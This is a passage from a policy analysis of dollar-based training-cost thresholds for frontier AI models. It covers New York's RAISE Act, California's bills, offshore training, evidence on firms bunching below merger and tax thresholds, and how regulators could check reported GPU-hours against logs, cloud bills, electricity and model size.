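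The phrase would work less well for a project in which thousands of volunteers each contribute computing time. The volunteers are plainly acting in concert, but it is unclear which of them would publish the safety protocol. *Practical Principles* leaves it to more detailed standards to address crowdsourced and federated training, in which many participants train one model on their own machines.

A developer could also exploit the six-month period without a partner. It could release its base model in January and start the next stage in August, when the release would be too old to count. Seven months is a long time to hold back a frontier model, but a developer that updates its models once a year would have to change very little. Cumulative counting across stages, as in the EU, has no such time limit.

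### Does the law still apply if the training happens abroad?

Training in another country can affect whether the law applies, what price the developer uses, and whether a regulator can enforce anything. A developer may gain on one of these but not the others.

The RAISE Act as passed applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", and any one of these was enough. A company that trained its model in Indonesia would still be covered if it offered the model to New Yorkers over the internet. The Act also counted a developer's own use as deployment, so a financial firm that trained a model abroad and used it only in its Manhattan office would be covered too. To escape the Act, a developer would have to keep the model out of New York altogether. Few companies with a consumer product would give up that market to avoid publishing a safety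 protocol, but a company that uses a model only in its laboratory in another state would lose little by keeping it out of New York.

The wording may leave a gap for distilled models. Suppose a laboratory trains a $140 million teacher model abroad, never uses it in New York, and offers New Yorkers only a $20 million model distilled from it. The smaller model is a frontier model under the distillation clause. But the laboratory could argue that the Act does not apply to the teacher, so the teacher's $140 million does not count towards the aggregate test. The scope clause probably limits which models carry duties without affecting which spending counts, but a court could decide otherwise.

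California's laws have no equivalent clause. Gluck notes that SB 53 does not expressly limit its scope to developers based in California, and that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for use beyond the state. A court would still want some connection between the developer and the state. SB 1047 would have been especially open to challenge because several of its duties applied before training began. A company that trained abroad could have objected that California was regulating its conduct in another country. A duty that begins when a developer offers its model to people in the state is easier to defend.

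According to Morrison Foerster, New York's 2026 amendment keeps the limit to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

### Does the price change?

New York's RAISE Act defines compute cost using average published prices "in the United States", so renting cheaper chips abroad does not lower the cost counted under the Act. Suppose the baseline run's 70 million GPU-hours cost $2 each at American prices and $1.40 each in the country where the developer rents its chips. The developer pays $98 million, but the run's compute cost under the Act is $140 million.

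SB 1047 referred to average cloud prices without naming a country. A developer that trained abroad could have argued that the relevant prices were those where it rented its chips, and reported a cost of $98 million. The attorney general could have replied that a California law means prices in California or the United States. The bill's text supports neither reading. Any future cost threshold should prevent this dispute by specifying prices "in the United States" or in another fixed market.

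A developer that trained abroad on chips with no American rental price, such as those of the Chinese company Huawei, would still have as much freedom to choose a favourable comparison as one that used custom chips at home.

### Can a regulator get records and collect a penalty?

Moving training to another country interferes most with gathering evidence. An American company that rents chips in Indonesia still has offices, staff and bank accounts at home, so a state can sue it, collect a penalty and demand the company's records. But the cloud provider's records are in Indonesia, and a state attorney general has no direct power over an Indonesian company with no business in the United States. If the developer claims to have used 45 million GPU-hours when it used 70 million, the provider's bills and usage logs are the best evidence that the claim is false, but they are also the records the state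 is least likely to get.

The RAISE Act as passed gave the attorney general access to a large developer's safety protocol on request, but no similar right to see cost records, even those held in New York.

A foreign developer is harder to investigate and penalize because its records and assets may also be abroad. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a penalty owed to a foreign government, so New York might be unable to collect its penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. The Act also allowed the attorney general to seek a court order, which could be more effective against a developer with paying customers in the state. An order has little effect if the developer has released its model's weights publicly, because people in New York already have copies.

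The ownership statement in A. 9449 would at least give the state the developer's principal place of business and three named contacts. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing one. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is unlikely to deter a company that can afford a frontier training run. The prohibition may matter more than the fine, since a company with customers in New York would not want to operate there unlawfully.

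### Evidence from export controls

No developer is known to have moved a training run abroad to stay below a training-cost threshold. The best evidence that such a move is practical is that Chinese companies have rented chips in third countries because the United States bans exporting the most advanced ones to China.

Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news report relaying Wall Street Journal findings, describes the most detailed case. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 Nvidia GB200 systems and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer, so INF Tech did not need to find spare capacity in an existing data centre. The report also mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained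 their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

These arrangements seem widespread. UDN's *美眾院出手堵雲端漏洞 阻陸企遠端存取禁運AI晶片*, a Taiwanese news report, says offshore rental is a common way for Chinese companies to obtain computing power and has sped up data centre construction in Southeast Asia.

The cases show that a company can train a large language model abroad, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for a run costing close to $100 million. Even if each of INF Tech's chips did the work of two and a half H100s, its cluster would need about 17 months to complete the baseline run. The $100 million in that case was the value of a contract for servers, not the cost of training any one model. Alibaba and ByteDance are more relevant because they train much larger models, but the report gives no figures for how much of that training took place abroad.

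These companies also had a different motive from an American developer's. They could not legally buy the chips they wanted at home and would otherwise have had to use slower Chinese ones, which justified a good deal of expense and inconvenience. An American developer can rent the same chips at home, and under the RAISE Act it would move only to avoid writing a safety protocol and reporting incidents. New York's scope and pricing rules remove most of the benefit of moving, so the main remaining reason would be to hide the number of GPU-hours, which goes beyond lawful planning into false reporting.

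### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered extending chip export controls to cover rental through the cloud. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, does not treat cloud computing as an export. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says cloud companies have relied on this position for nearly twenty years. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise companies that provide access without a licence.

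The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. It still needed the president's signature and the approval of the Senate, where members of both parties had sponsored a companion bill. It had apparently not become law by late June. When Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a separate Cloud Security Act on June 26, they still described rented computing as a gap in the export controls, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Their bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Export controls were still in dispute on September 23, when Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Democrats pressing the president over his dealings with Xi Jinping.

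If the Remote Access Security Act passes, it could produce some of the evidence needed to enforce a cost threshold. Crowell & Moring expects that cloud companies would have to verify their customers more carefully and document individual transactions. These records could show who rented which chips and for how long, though customer checks are only useful if the provider knows what the customer is doing. However, the records would serve a federal agency concerned with foreign access to American technology. An American developer that rented chips in Indonesia to obscure its training costs would probably not need a licence, and New York's attorney general would have no new right to see the provider's bills.

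## Do firms avoid dollar thresholds when the law lets them value themselves?

AI developers have never had much reason to avoid a training-cost threshold. California's never became law, and New York's was in force for at most eight days in March 2026, after lawmakers had agreed to replace it.

The evidence on avoidance therefore comes from other fields, and most of it consists of counts of companies or deals by size. Both normally become gradually rarer as size increases, so there should be only slightly more of them just below an arbitrary figure than just above it. If there are many more just below a legal threshold, and fewer than expected just above, somebody is probably adjusting either the activity or the reported number. Economists call this pattern bunching. It does not show how the adjustment happened, because a firm that stops growing at the threshold and a firm that hides its last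 few sales both report a size just below it.

### Merger notification

In the United States, companies planning a merger above a certain value must notify the antitrust agencies, which then have up to 30 days for a first review. Congress raised the threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2000, and it now changes each year in line with national income.

The federal merger-filing threshold is the closest match to a training-cost threshold because the buyer sometimes sets the value. The value of unlisted shares is normally the agreed price. But if the price is undetermined, for instance because part of it depends on future sales, the buyer's board, or someone it appoints, must determine the fair market value in good faith. If that value is below the threshold, the companies generally file nothing. The RAISE Act as passed similarly relied on a "reasonable" assessment of cost by whoever trained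 the model.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, examined 19,886 American deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They grouped the deals into $2.5 million bins by each deal's distance from that year's threshold. The bin just below the threshold held 176 deals, 45% more than the 121 expected, while the bin just above it held 96, compared with 141 expected.

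These expected figures exaggerate the effect somewhat. Each is the average of the two neighbouring bins, so the expected count on each side of the threshold is partly based on the distorted count on the other side. The averages imply that the next bins out held about 146 and 106 deals. A straight line between those counts gives about 133 expected deals just below the threshold, which reduces the excess to 43 deals, or about a third more than expected. This effect is still large and falls within the 28% to 45% range that Kepler and colleagues report.

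Their other checks mostly support avoidance as the explanation. They found no bunching in hotels and real estate, which are exempt from notification, or around the following year's threshold. They also tried 50 false thresholds, up to 25% above or below the real one, and only one produced a stronger result.

Discretion over valuation explains some of the bunching. In some deals, the buyer pays part of the price later if the purchased company meets agreed goals. This part, called an earnout, gives the buyer more room to choose a value. Earnouts appeared in 16% of deals up to 10% below the threshold and in 11% of deals up to 10% above it. But about five in six deals just below the threshold had no earnout, so most of the bunching probably has another cause.

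In many deals, the companies seem to have changed the actual terms. The buyer offers a lower price and compensates the seller's side with benefits that don't raise the stated value, such as longer insurance cover for the seller's directors or a job for its chief executive. Buyers kept a tie of this kind with the chief executive in 80% of deals just below the threshold and 68% just above. Kepler and colleagues also conclude that listed buyers paid lower premiums for private companies in deals just below the threshold. That finding depends on their statistical controls, because the raw average premiums, 55% and 57%, hardly differ.

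These deals fall somewhere between a real change and a change in reporting, because the buyer pays less but acquires a business of the same size. A startup that gets cheap computing from an investor in return for shares makes a similar trade.

An outside price seems to limit avoidance in mergers too. When listed companies bought private ones, about 240 deals fell just below the threshold and 170 just above, but there were about 30 on each side when the target was also listed. A listed target has a share price and shareholders who would object to a low offer. The second group has only about 60 deals, but the contrast suggests that an independent price constrains buyers more than a duty of good faith does.

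The risk of punishment may also matter. Kepler and colleagues discuss a 2020 study by the economist Thomas Wollmann, who found no bunching among mergers of American kidney dialysis companies and attributed this to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification. A merger below the notification threshold is still illegal if it substantially lessens competition, and antitrust agencies can investigate such deals and seek to undo them years later. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission began examining every unreported acquisition that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made since 2010. By contrast, a developer below New York's cost threshold would have had no duties under the RAISE Act, so regulators would have had nothing to review later unless its cost figure was wrong.

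### The deals that nobody manipulated

Bunching is the most visible response to a threshold, but it may be a small part of the total. Kepler and colleagues found at most 55 extra deals just below the notification threshold over 19 years, or about three a year. They also cite Wollmann (2019), who estimated that after Congress raised the threshold, there were as many as 324 additional mergers a year between companies in the same industry as a result. This was a real change in behaviour, since those companies could make deals without advance review and did not need to understate any valuation.

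Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (2024) separates the effect of missing scrutiny from that of manipulation by studying unreported purchases of listed companies, whose size is hard to manipulate. Compared with reported mergers, these purchases led to less research spending, fewer patents and less capital investment, and industries became more concentrated. Unreported deals are also smaller, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers adjusted for size. Still, their results and Wollmann's suggest that the level of a threshold can matter more than cheating near it. For example, a $100 million threshold would not cover a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train, even if the developer reported its costs accurately.

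### Spanish firms and closer tax monitoring

Evidence of false reporting is stronger in Spain, where a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and they are more experienced, but the firms pay tax under the same rules as smaller ones. Crossing €6 million therefore changes little except how closely the tax authority monitors a firm.

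Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, used the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution away from the threshold and compared its prediction with the actual number of firms just below the threshold. They then divided the excess by the height of the curve to convert it into euros. For example, if the curve predicts 1,000 firms per million euros of revenue and 94 more firms than predicted are just below the threshold, firms have moved down by an average of €94,000. The paper's actual estimate was also €94,000, or about 1.6% of revenue.

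The average includes firms that did not react. Firms that did react lowered their reported revenue by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. Avoidance was common, but many firms still reported revenues just above €6 million.

Much of the response seems to have been misreporting. If firms had only cut production, materials and wages should both have been a larger share of revenue just above the threshold than just below it. The wage share was higher just above the threshold, but the materials share was sharply lower. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that firms below the threshold were hiding sales, and probably also overstating materials and understating wages. They caution that the ratios do not prove a causal effect, though the pattern does rule out lower production as the whole explanation.

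Over the same period, small firms in Spain could get a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but they did not bunch at the revenue limit for that benefit. Firms apparently cared more about avoiding auditors than about a lower rate. A smaller spike also appeared near €4.75 million, where firms can face an external audit of their accounts, although that rule also depends on other measures of size.

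Bunching was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing, where the average response was €110,000 to €150,000. For retailers, restaurants and hotels, it was only €60,000 to €70,000. Paper trails may explain the difference. A manufacturer's customers claim tax credits for their purchases, so each sale appears in two companies' records and an auditor can compare them. A restaurant's cash sales are hard to trace however many auditors there are, so the manufacturer has more to lose from closer monitoring. The records alone did not stop manufacturers from understating their sales, and their stronger bunching does not mean that they evade more tax than restaurants.

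A developer that rents its chips is in the same position as the manufacturer, because its cloud provider has matching bills. The Spanish evidence suggests that those bills will deter a false figure only if somebody might check them while the developer is still below the threshold. The RAISE Act as passed gave nobody the job of checking developers below the threshold.

The study is also relevant to the revenue test that replaced New York's cost test, because the Spanish threshold was based on revenue too. Firms understated their revenue by several percent even though the tax authority's computers cross-checked every firm's returns. Some may have moved sales into a second company instead. The Spanish tax agency has documented such splits, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite similar evidence of Japanese firms that posed as several small ones to avoid value-added tax. But firms with €6 million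 in sales are a poor guide to how a company with $500 million would behave, since larger companies usually also face outside auditors and investors.

### Would AI developers do the same?

Developers just above a threshold have the strongest incentive to avoid it. Under the RAISE Act as passed, a developer whose only model cost $101 million would have had the same duties as one that spent $1 billion. Penalties did not depend on the model's cost. According to Morrison Foerster, they could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. A $10 million penalty is about a tenth of the cost of the smaller model and a hundredth of the cost of the larger one. SB 1047 had less of this disparity because it tied its maximum penalties to the cost of the model's computing.

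Developers planning runs close to the threshold also sacrifice the least model performance by staying below it. The table estimates how much a model's prediction error would rise if a developer cut a planned run to $100 million at a fixed price per operation. The estimates use the Chinchilla scaling law, on which Pistillo and Villalobos based their fine-tuning rule.

| Planned cost | Cut in computation | Increase in error |
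|---|---|---|
| $105 million | 5% | 0.7% |
| $140 million | 29% | 5% |
| $500 million | 80% | 27% |
| $1 billion | 90% | 41% |

An increase of 0.7% is smaller than the roughly 1% variation that Pistillo and Villalobos allowed for, so the developer might not notice it. Nobody competing at the frontier would accept a 41% increase to avoid writing a safety protocol. A developer can also aim at the threshold more precisely than a Spanish manufacturer can, because it can stop a training run at almost any step, whereas a large order is either in the accounts or not.

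How many developers would be close enough to care? Published estimates put few models there. GPT-4.5's final run was above the threshold even on the lowest estimate, while those at MiniMax and Z.ai were far below it. Costs at the frontier have also grown by about 2.4 times a year, according to Cottier and colleagues, which carries a developer past the threshold quickly. Suppose a developer trains one flagship model a year and its costs grow at that rate. If its starting point is random on a logarithmic scale, the chance that one of its models costs between $100 million and $110 million is:

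ln(1.10) / ln(2.4) = 0.11

Only about one developer in nine would ever face the choice at that distance from the threshold. But a developer that could defend a price of $1.42 per GPU-hour instead of $2 could bring a run of up to $141 million below the threshold, and the chance of having a model in that wider range is 39%. Loose rules on price therefore make the threshold worth avoiding for several times as many developers. Even then, avoidance usually works for only one generation, because the next model would cost 2.4 times as much. A developer that trails the frontier on a steady budget could stay just below the threshold for longer.

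The largest developers also have little to gain from avoiding the threshold. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's amendment, the major ones already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so being covered mainly makes their existing promises enforceable. They may also want to be known for the scale of their training, which helps attract investors and staff. But a developer that wants to look efficient has a commercial reason, as well as a legal one, to publish a low figure. DeepSeek became famous for how little it said V3 cost to train.

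The developers most likely to avoid a threshold may be the ones that most need regulating. Kepler and colleagues found that bunching came largely from companies buying direct competitors, the mergers most likely to face objections in a review. By the same logic, a developer that has no safety protocol, or has test results it doesn't want to publish, gains more from staying below $100 million than one that already has the required documents ready.

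Counting models will probably never show whether developers avoid a dollar threshold. Kepler and colleagues needed almost 20,000 deals to detect a few dozen extra ones just below the reporting threshold, and very few companies can spend close to $100 million on training a model. A single model at $98 million could be avoidance or coincidence, and only the developer's internal plans would show which. The EU could produce more direct evidence, because its computation threshold is in force and a provider that meets it must notify the European Commission. The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, which would leave a record of the dispute. But a provider that stopped training just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, would not have to notify the Commission.

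## How could a regulator check the cost a developer reports?

A developer's records and those of its suppliers might show whether it reported a $98 million cost honestly, which counting models cannot do. The reported cost is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by a price. The acceptable price depends mostly on how the law defines it, so a regulator checking the facts has to check the number of GPU-hours.

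If the law gives it access, a regulator can check the reported chip hours against records kept for reasons unrelated to the threshold, such as engineers' logs of chip activity, the finance department's records of bills paid, and the electricity company's meter readings. To go undetected, a false figure would have to agree with all of these records.

### Logs, bills and chip purchases

On a large cluster, a program called a job scheduler assigns chips to each task and records which chips the task used and when it started and stopped. Adding up the entries for a training run gives its GPU-hours directly, and no other record comes as close to the number the developer has to report.

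However, the developer keeps these logs and its engineers choose the job names, so a job called "data experiment 14" may have been part of the final run. The record of a long run is also split into many pieces. Erben and colleagues note that some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes, so a 90-day run could stop and restart more than 4,000 times. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run instead of a log for every chip. This is practical, but averages make it easier for a developer to leave out some of the pieces.

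An auditor can check whether the developer left any training jobs off its list. Training proceeds in numbered steps, and a run that restarts continues from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If one listed job ends at step 400,000 and the next begins at step 500,000, the developer has omitted the work that covered the steps in between.

Cloud bills are stronger evidence because another company produces them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews what cloud providers already record about their customers. Providers base bills on the hardware a customer requested and how long the customer had it, and customers would find these data very hard or impossible to alter. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could distort those readings by changing how its program runs, though this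 would probably slow the program down. Providers normally cannot see the customer's code or data.

A bill therefore shows how many hours the developer rented, but not what it used them for. Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper bound for any single run. If a developer reports a run of 61 million hours and rented 65 million in the same period, it can have hidden at most 4 million hours on that provider's chips. If it rented 300 million, it could have hidden up to 239 million, so the bill is of little use for checking the claim.

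Under long contracts, what a developer pays may also not match the computing it uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion over several years, whether or not it uses the capacity. When it runs short, it buys extra capacity for short periods, usually at a higher unit price. Dividing the amount paid by a typical hourly price could therefore greatly overstate or understate the hours used, so a regulator should ask the provider for the actual hours.

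If a developer owns its chips, its purchase orders and asset register show how many it had and from what date. A regulator can use these to calculate the most chip-hours the developer could have used. For example, 30,000 chips running continuously for 90 days supply 64.8 million chip-hours. Depreciation records add little, because the yearly charge depends on the useful life the company chose and is usually the same whether a chip trained a model, served customers or sat idle.

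An auditor who checked only chip purchases and cloud bills could miss a very large cluster of leased chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom for computing capacity based on Google's TPUs, at a rent of about $161 billion.

### Electricity

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the electricity consumed during training to estimate how many hours the chips ran, then compare the result with the developer's own estimate. An advantage of this check is that nobody can relabel the readings on a utility's meter afterwards. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption.

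An electricity meter may cover a whole building, so its reading can include cooling, experiments and chips that serve customers as well as the training run. Converting the reading into chip-hours also requires a figure for power per chip, which varies between sites. A regulator could measure that figure by having the developer run a known job on the same cluster.

Electricity use is better evidence of how long chips ran than of how many operations they performed. Heim and colleagues point out that power use does not rise in proportion to performance, so a regulator cannot work out utilisation from a meter reading. A chip waiting for data may still draw a good deal of power.

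### The model's size and training data

A regulator can also estimate the computation from the model itself, without any record of the hardware:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token the model reads during training, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 operations with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

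In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula should count only these active ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To perform them in the 2.664 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for pre-training, the chips would have needed to average 35% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is unremarkable. Counting all 671 billion parameters would imply that the chips ran at more than six times their peak speed.

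So DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but they could still be false, because DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the hours. Only the number of parameters can be checked independently, since anyone can download the weights and count them.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the formula, because much of the computing goes into generating text that the model never trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. The formula, applied to the 0.2 trillion tokens used for training, gives 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Generating the answers adds 1.6 × 10^24, which brings the total to 2.1 × 10^24, more than four times the formula's result.

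The difference in dollars is larger still, because chips run at low utilisation while a model is generating text. At 10% utilisation, this stage takes 5.8 million GPU-hours and costs about $13 million at $2.20 an hour. The formula at 40% utilisation would give less than $1 million. No standard multiplier would correct the error, because a developer may keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred, as Erben and colleagues observe about synthetic data. Scheduler logs are therefore much better evidence than the formula for this kind of training.

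The formula also needs an accurate count of every token the model processes, including repeats. Training twice on a dataset of 25 trillion tokens therefore counts as 50 trillion. A developer that reported the dataset's size instead would halve the estimate without lying outright. Multiplying the number of training steps by the tokens in each step gives the correct figure, and the checkpoints usually record the number of steps.

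Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on hardware records, partly because developers are more secretive about a model's design and data than about chip use. They would keep the formula as a cross-check. That seems right for a dollar threshold, because cost is calculated from chip-hours, and the formula gives chip-hours only if someone assumes a utilisation rate.

### A worked reconciliation

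Suppose a developer reports a run of 61 million H100 hours at $1.50 each, or $91.5 million. Its model has 400 billion active parameters and processed 50 trillion tokens in training. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the computation threshold in the California and New York bills, so the developer's duties depend on the dollar figure.

The claimed hours imply a utilisation of:

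1.2 × 10^26 / (61 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12) = 55%

The regulator thinks 40% and $2.20 an hour are more likely, and assumes each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. The table compares the two accounts of the run.

| | Developer's report | Regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation at 16-bit | 55% | 40% |
| GPU-hours | 61 million | 84 million |
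| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.20 |
| Cost | $91.5 million | $185 million |
| Electricity | 85 GWh | 118 GWh |
| Duration on 30,000 chips | 85 days | 117 days |

The regulator needs to be right about only the price or the hours to show that the training cost exceeds $100 million. The developer's 61 million hours cost $134 million at $2.20 an hour, and the regulator's 84 million hours cost $126 million even at $1.50 an hour.

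The argument about price is mainly legal. If the law asks for an average market price, an invoice for $2.20 would not prove that a reported price of $1.50 was false. The invoice would be suspicious if the developer had said it paid $1.50.

A utilisation of 55% is high but possible, since Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. A common innocent explanation is that the developer trained at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the chips' peak speed, so the same hours imply a utilisation of only 28%. The training settings would show which precision the developer used. If it was 16-bit, and the engineers recorded 40% utilisation in their weekly reports, the claimed hours are almost certainly too low.

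The meter can help a regulator decide between the two accounts. A reading near 85 GWh would support the developer's. A reading of 118 GWh would leave 33 GWh unexplained, or about 23 million GPU-hours at 1.4 kilowatts. Other work at the same site could easily account for that gap. An inefficient building could too, because the developer's 61 million GPU-hours would use nearly all of the 118 GWh at 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Hardware failures would explain little of the gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

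At $2.20 each, 23 million GPU-hours are worth $51 million, so the developer ought to know how it used them. If it can list customer traffic or experiments on other models, the gap has an innocent explanation. The gap looks much more suspicious if the missing hours went to jobs that started from this model's checkpoints, or if the scheduler shows that the whole cluster was used for this model for 117 days.

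A developer that cheated carefully would adjust more than one number. If it reported 36 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, its 61 million hours would imply an ordinary 40% utilisation, and the computation would fall to 8.6 × 10^25 operations, below the computation threshold. The reported figures would then agree with one another, and only a record outside the report, such as the meter, the provider's bill or the step count in a checkpoint, would contradict them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's disclosures with one another does not fully protect against fraud.

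The tolerance they suggest is also too loose for this purpose. They would treat an implausibly large difference between two estimates of the computation, meaning more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. In the example, the claimed and estimated hours differ by a factor of 1.4, so the claim would not be flagged. With a tenfold tolerance, a regulator can catch a developer that hides most of an enormous run, but can't check whether a run reported at $91.5 million actually stayed below a $100 million threshold.

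### What company accounts can prove

A regulator could check the reported cost against the company's annual accounts, which an auditor has already checked and which carry legal penalties if false. The total spent on computing sets a ceiling on what the company paid to train any one model. But companies seldom break that total down by model.

A company's total spending on R&D computing sets an upper limit on the cost of any single training run. In the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), both totals exceed $100 million, so neither rules out a single run above the threshold. Denain and Wu's much lower figures for the final runs had to come from other information.

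A total below $100 million would show that a model was under the threshold if the rule counted actual spending, but not necessarily if it used market prices. For example, $90 million spent at an investor's price of $1.20 an hour would count as $165 million at a market price of $2.20.

A company's accounts become less informative as it grows. Anthropic's share prospectus, made public on October 26, 2026, reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts third-quarter spending at about $5 billion. In the first half, Anthropic spent an average of $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure, so $100 million covered about two days.

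Tom's Hardware reports that the prospectus describes computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how Anthropic divides it. The outlet made its own estimate by subtracting the $2.38 billion cost of serving customers and up to $640 million for free use, which left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. That category includes every model in development and the staff's own use of Claude. It very likely includes a run that cost more than $100 million, but a regulator could not tell from the accounts which model that run produced.

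The dates and units do not match a training run either. Anthropic records the expense when capacity becomes available, which may be before it uses the capacity for training. It also uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so converting the total into GPU-hours requires knowing the mix. US rules require an audit of annual accounts but not of half-year figures.

Some suppliers own part of the developer they bill. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values each of their stakes at more than $100 billion at the offer price. It also lists Broadcom, AMD and Microsoft, all suppliers, among the buyers of a $26 billion private placement. A regulator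 therefore could not assume that these suppliers' invoices show market prices, although none of this is evidence that Anthropic pays too little. The hours on the invoices would still be useful.

The public has even less information about OpenAI's costs. The company filed its listing documents confidentially in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), and has since postponed the listing until next year. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times figure for OpenAI's total spending in 2025. A company-wide total from a press report is not enough to check the cost of one model, though a regulator with access to the underlying accounts would be better able to check it.

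### How close to the threshold is an outside estimate still useful?

Researchers outside the developer have to guess some of the inputs. A 2022 study found that, with such guesses, estimates from hardware and from model size usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar estimates when developers disclose everything needed.

That factor measures how much the two methods disagree, and the true error could be larger if both rely on the same false disclosure. Evidence of true costs is scarce. Cottier and colleagues found independent evidence for only two models, BLOOM and OPT, and their estimates for these were off by factors of 1.3 to 2.8.

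Small differences in assumptions can matter even when the inputs look precise. Heim and colleagues say that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the peak chip speed used in the baseline run, the same setup would perform almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations. They may have assumed a slower version of the chip or rounded up, but an outsider who used their figure would overstate the chip-hours by more than half.

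Estimates for closed models are much less precise. For GPT-4.5, multiplying the lowest values in Epoch AI's ranges gives $130 million, and multiplying the highest gives $1.2 billion, about nine times as much. Epoch AI's range for MiniMax's Hailuo 02 is proportionally even wider, with an upper end of $51 million. Both estimates are still precise enough to place the model above or below a $100 million threshold, because neither range includes that figure.

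The estimate must also cover the same work that the law counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training computation, and that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. Such an estimate will be too low if the law also counts reinforcement learning or experiments.

Erben and colleagues suggest another outside check, inferring the computation from how well the model performs. This could expose a model that is far too capable for its reported size. It is much weaker near a threshold, because training methods keep improving. The same article on compute thresholds cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the computing budget every nine months. Two equally capable models trained nine months apart could therefore differ by a factor of two in computation, even if both developers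 reported accurately.

If an outside estimate may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, it stops being decisive between $50 million and $200 million. That is a wide band for an industry whose costs grow 2.4 times a year. A developer that trains one flagship model a year at that rate would have, on average:

ln(200 / 50) / ln(2.4) = 1.6

models in the uncertain band, so every such developer would pass through it at least once. Outside estimates are good enough to decide whom to inspect, but not to decide whether a developer in that band has broken the law.

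Inspection can considerably narrow the range of costs in doubt. If the regulator fixes the price and uses bills and logs to establish the hours to within 5%, that range is only about $95 million to $105 million. By the same calculation, about one developer in nine would ever have a model in that range. However, the 5% covers only counting errors. The regulator and developer could also disagree about whether a $10 million restart belonged to the final run, which no meter or invoice could resolve and which could move a model across the threshold.

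## Can computing providers reveal a training run that was split or not reported?

A regulator can check a training cost only if the developer reports one, and under the RAISE Act as passed, a developer below the threshold had nothing to file. When no cost is reported, the regulator first has to find out that a large run took place. The obvious outsiders to ask are the companies that rented out the chips.

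### What cloud providers could do

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. Governments already use banks this way to look for money laundering, and airlines to check passengers' identities. The proposal would involve far fewer cloud providers than there are banks, and each provider typically serves several AI developers.

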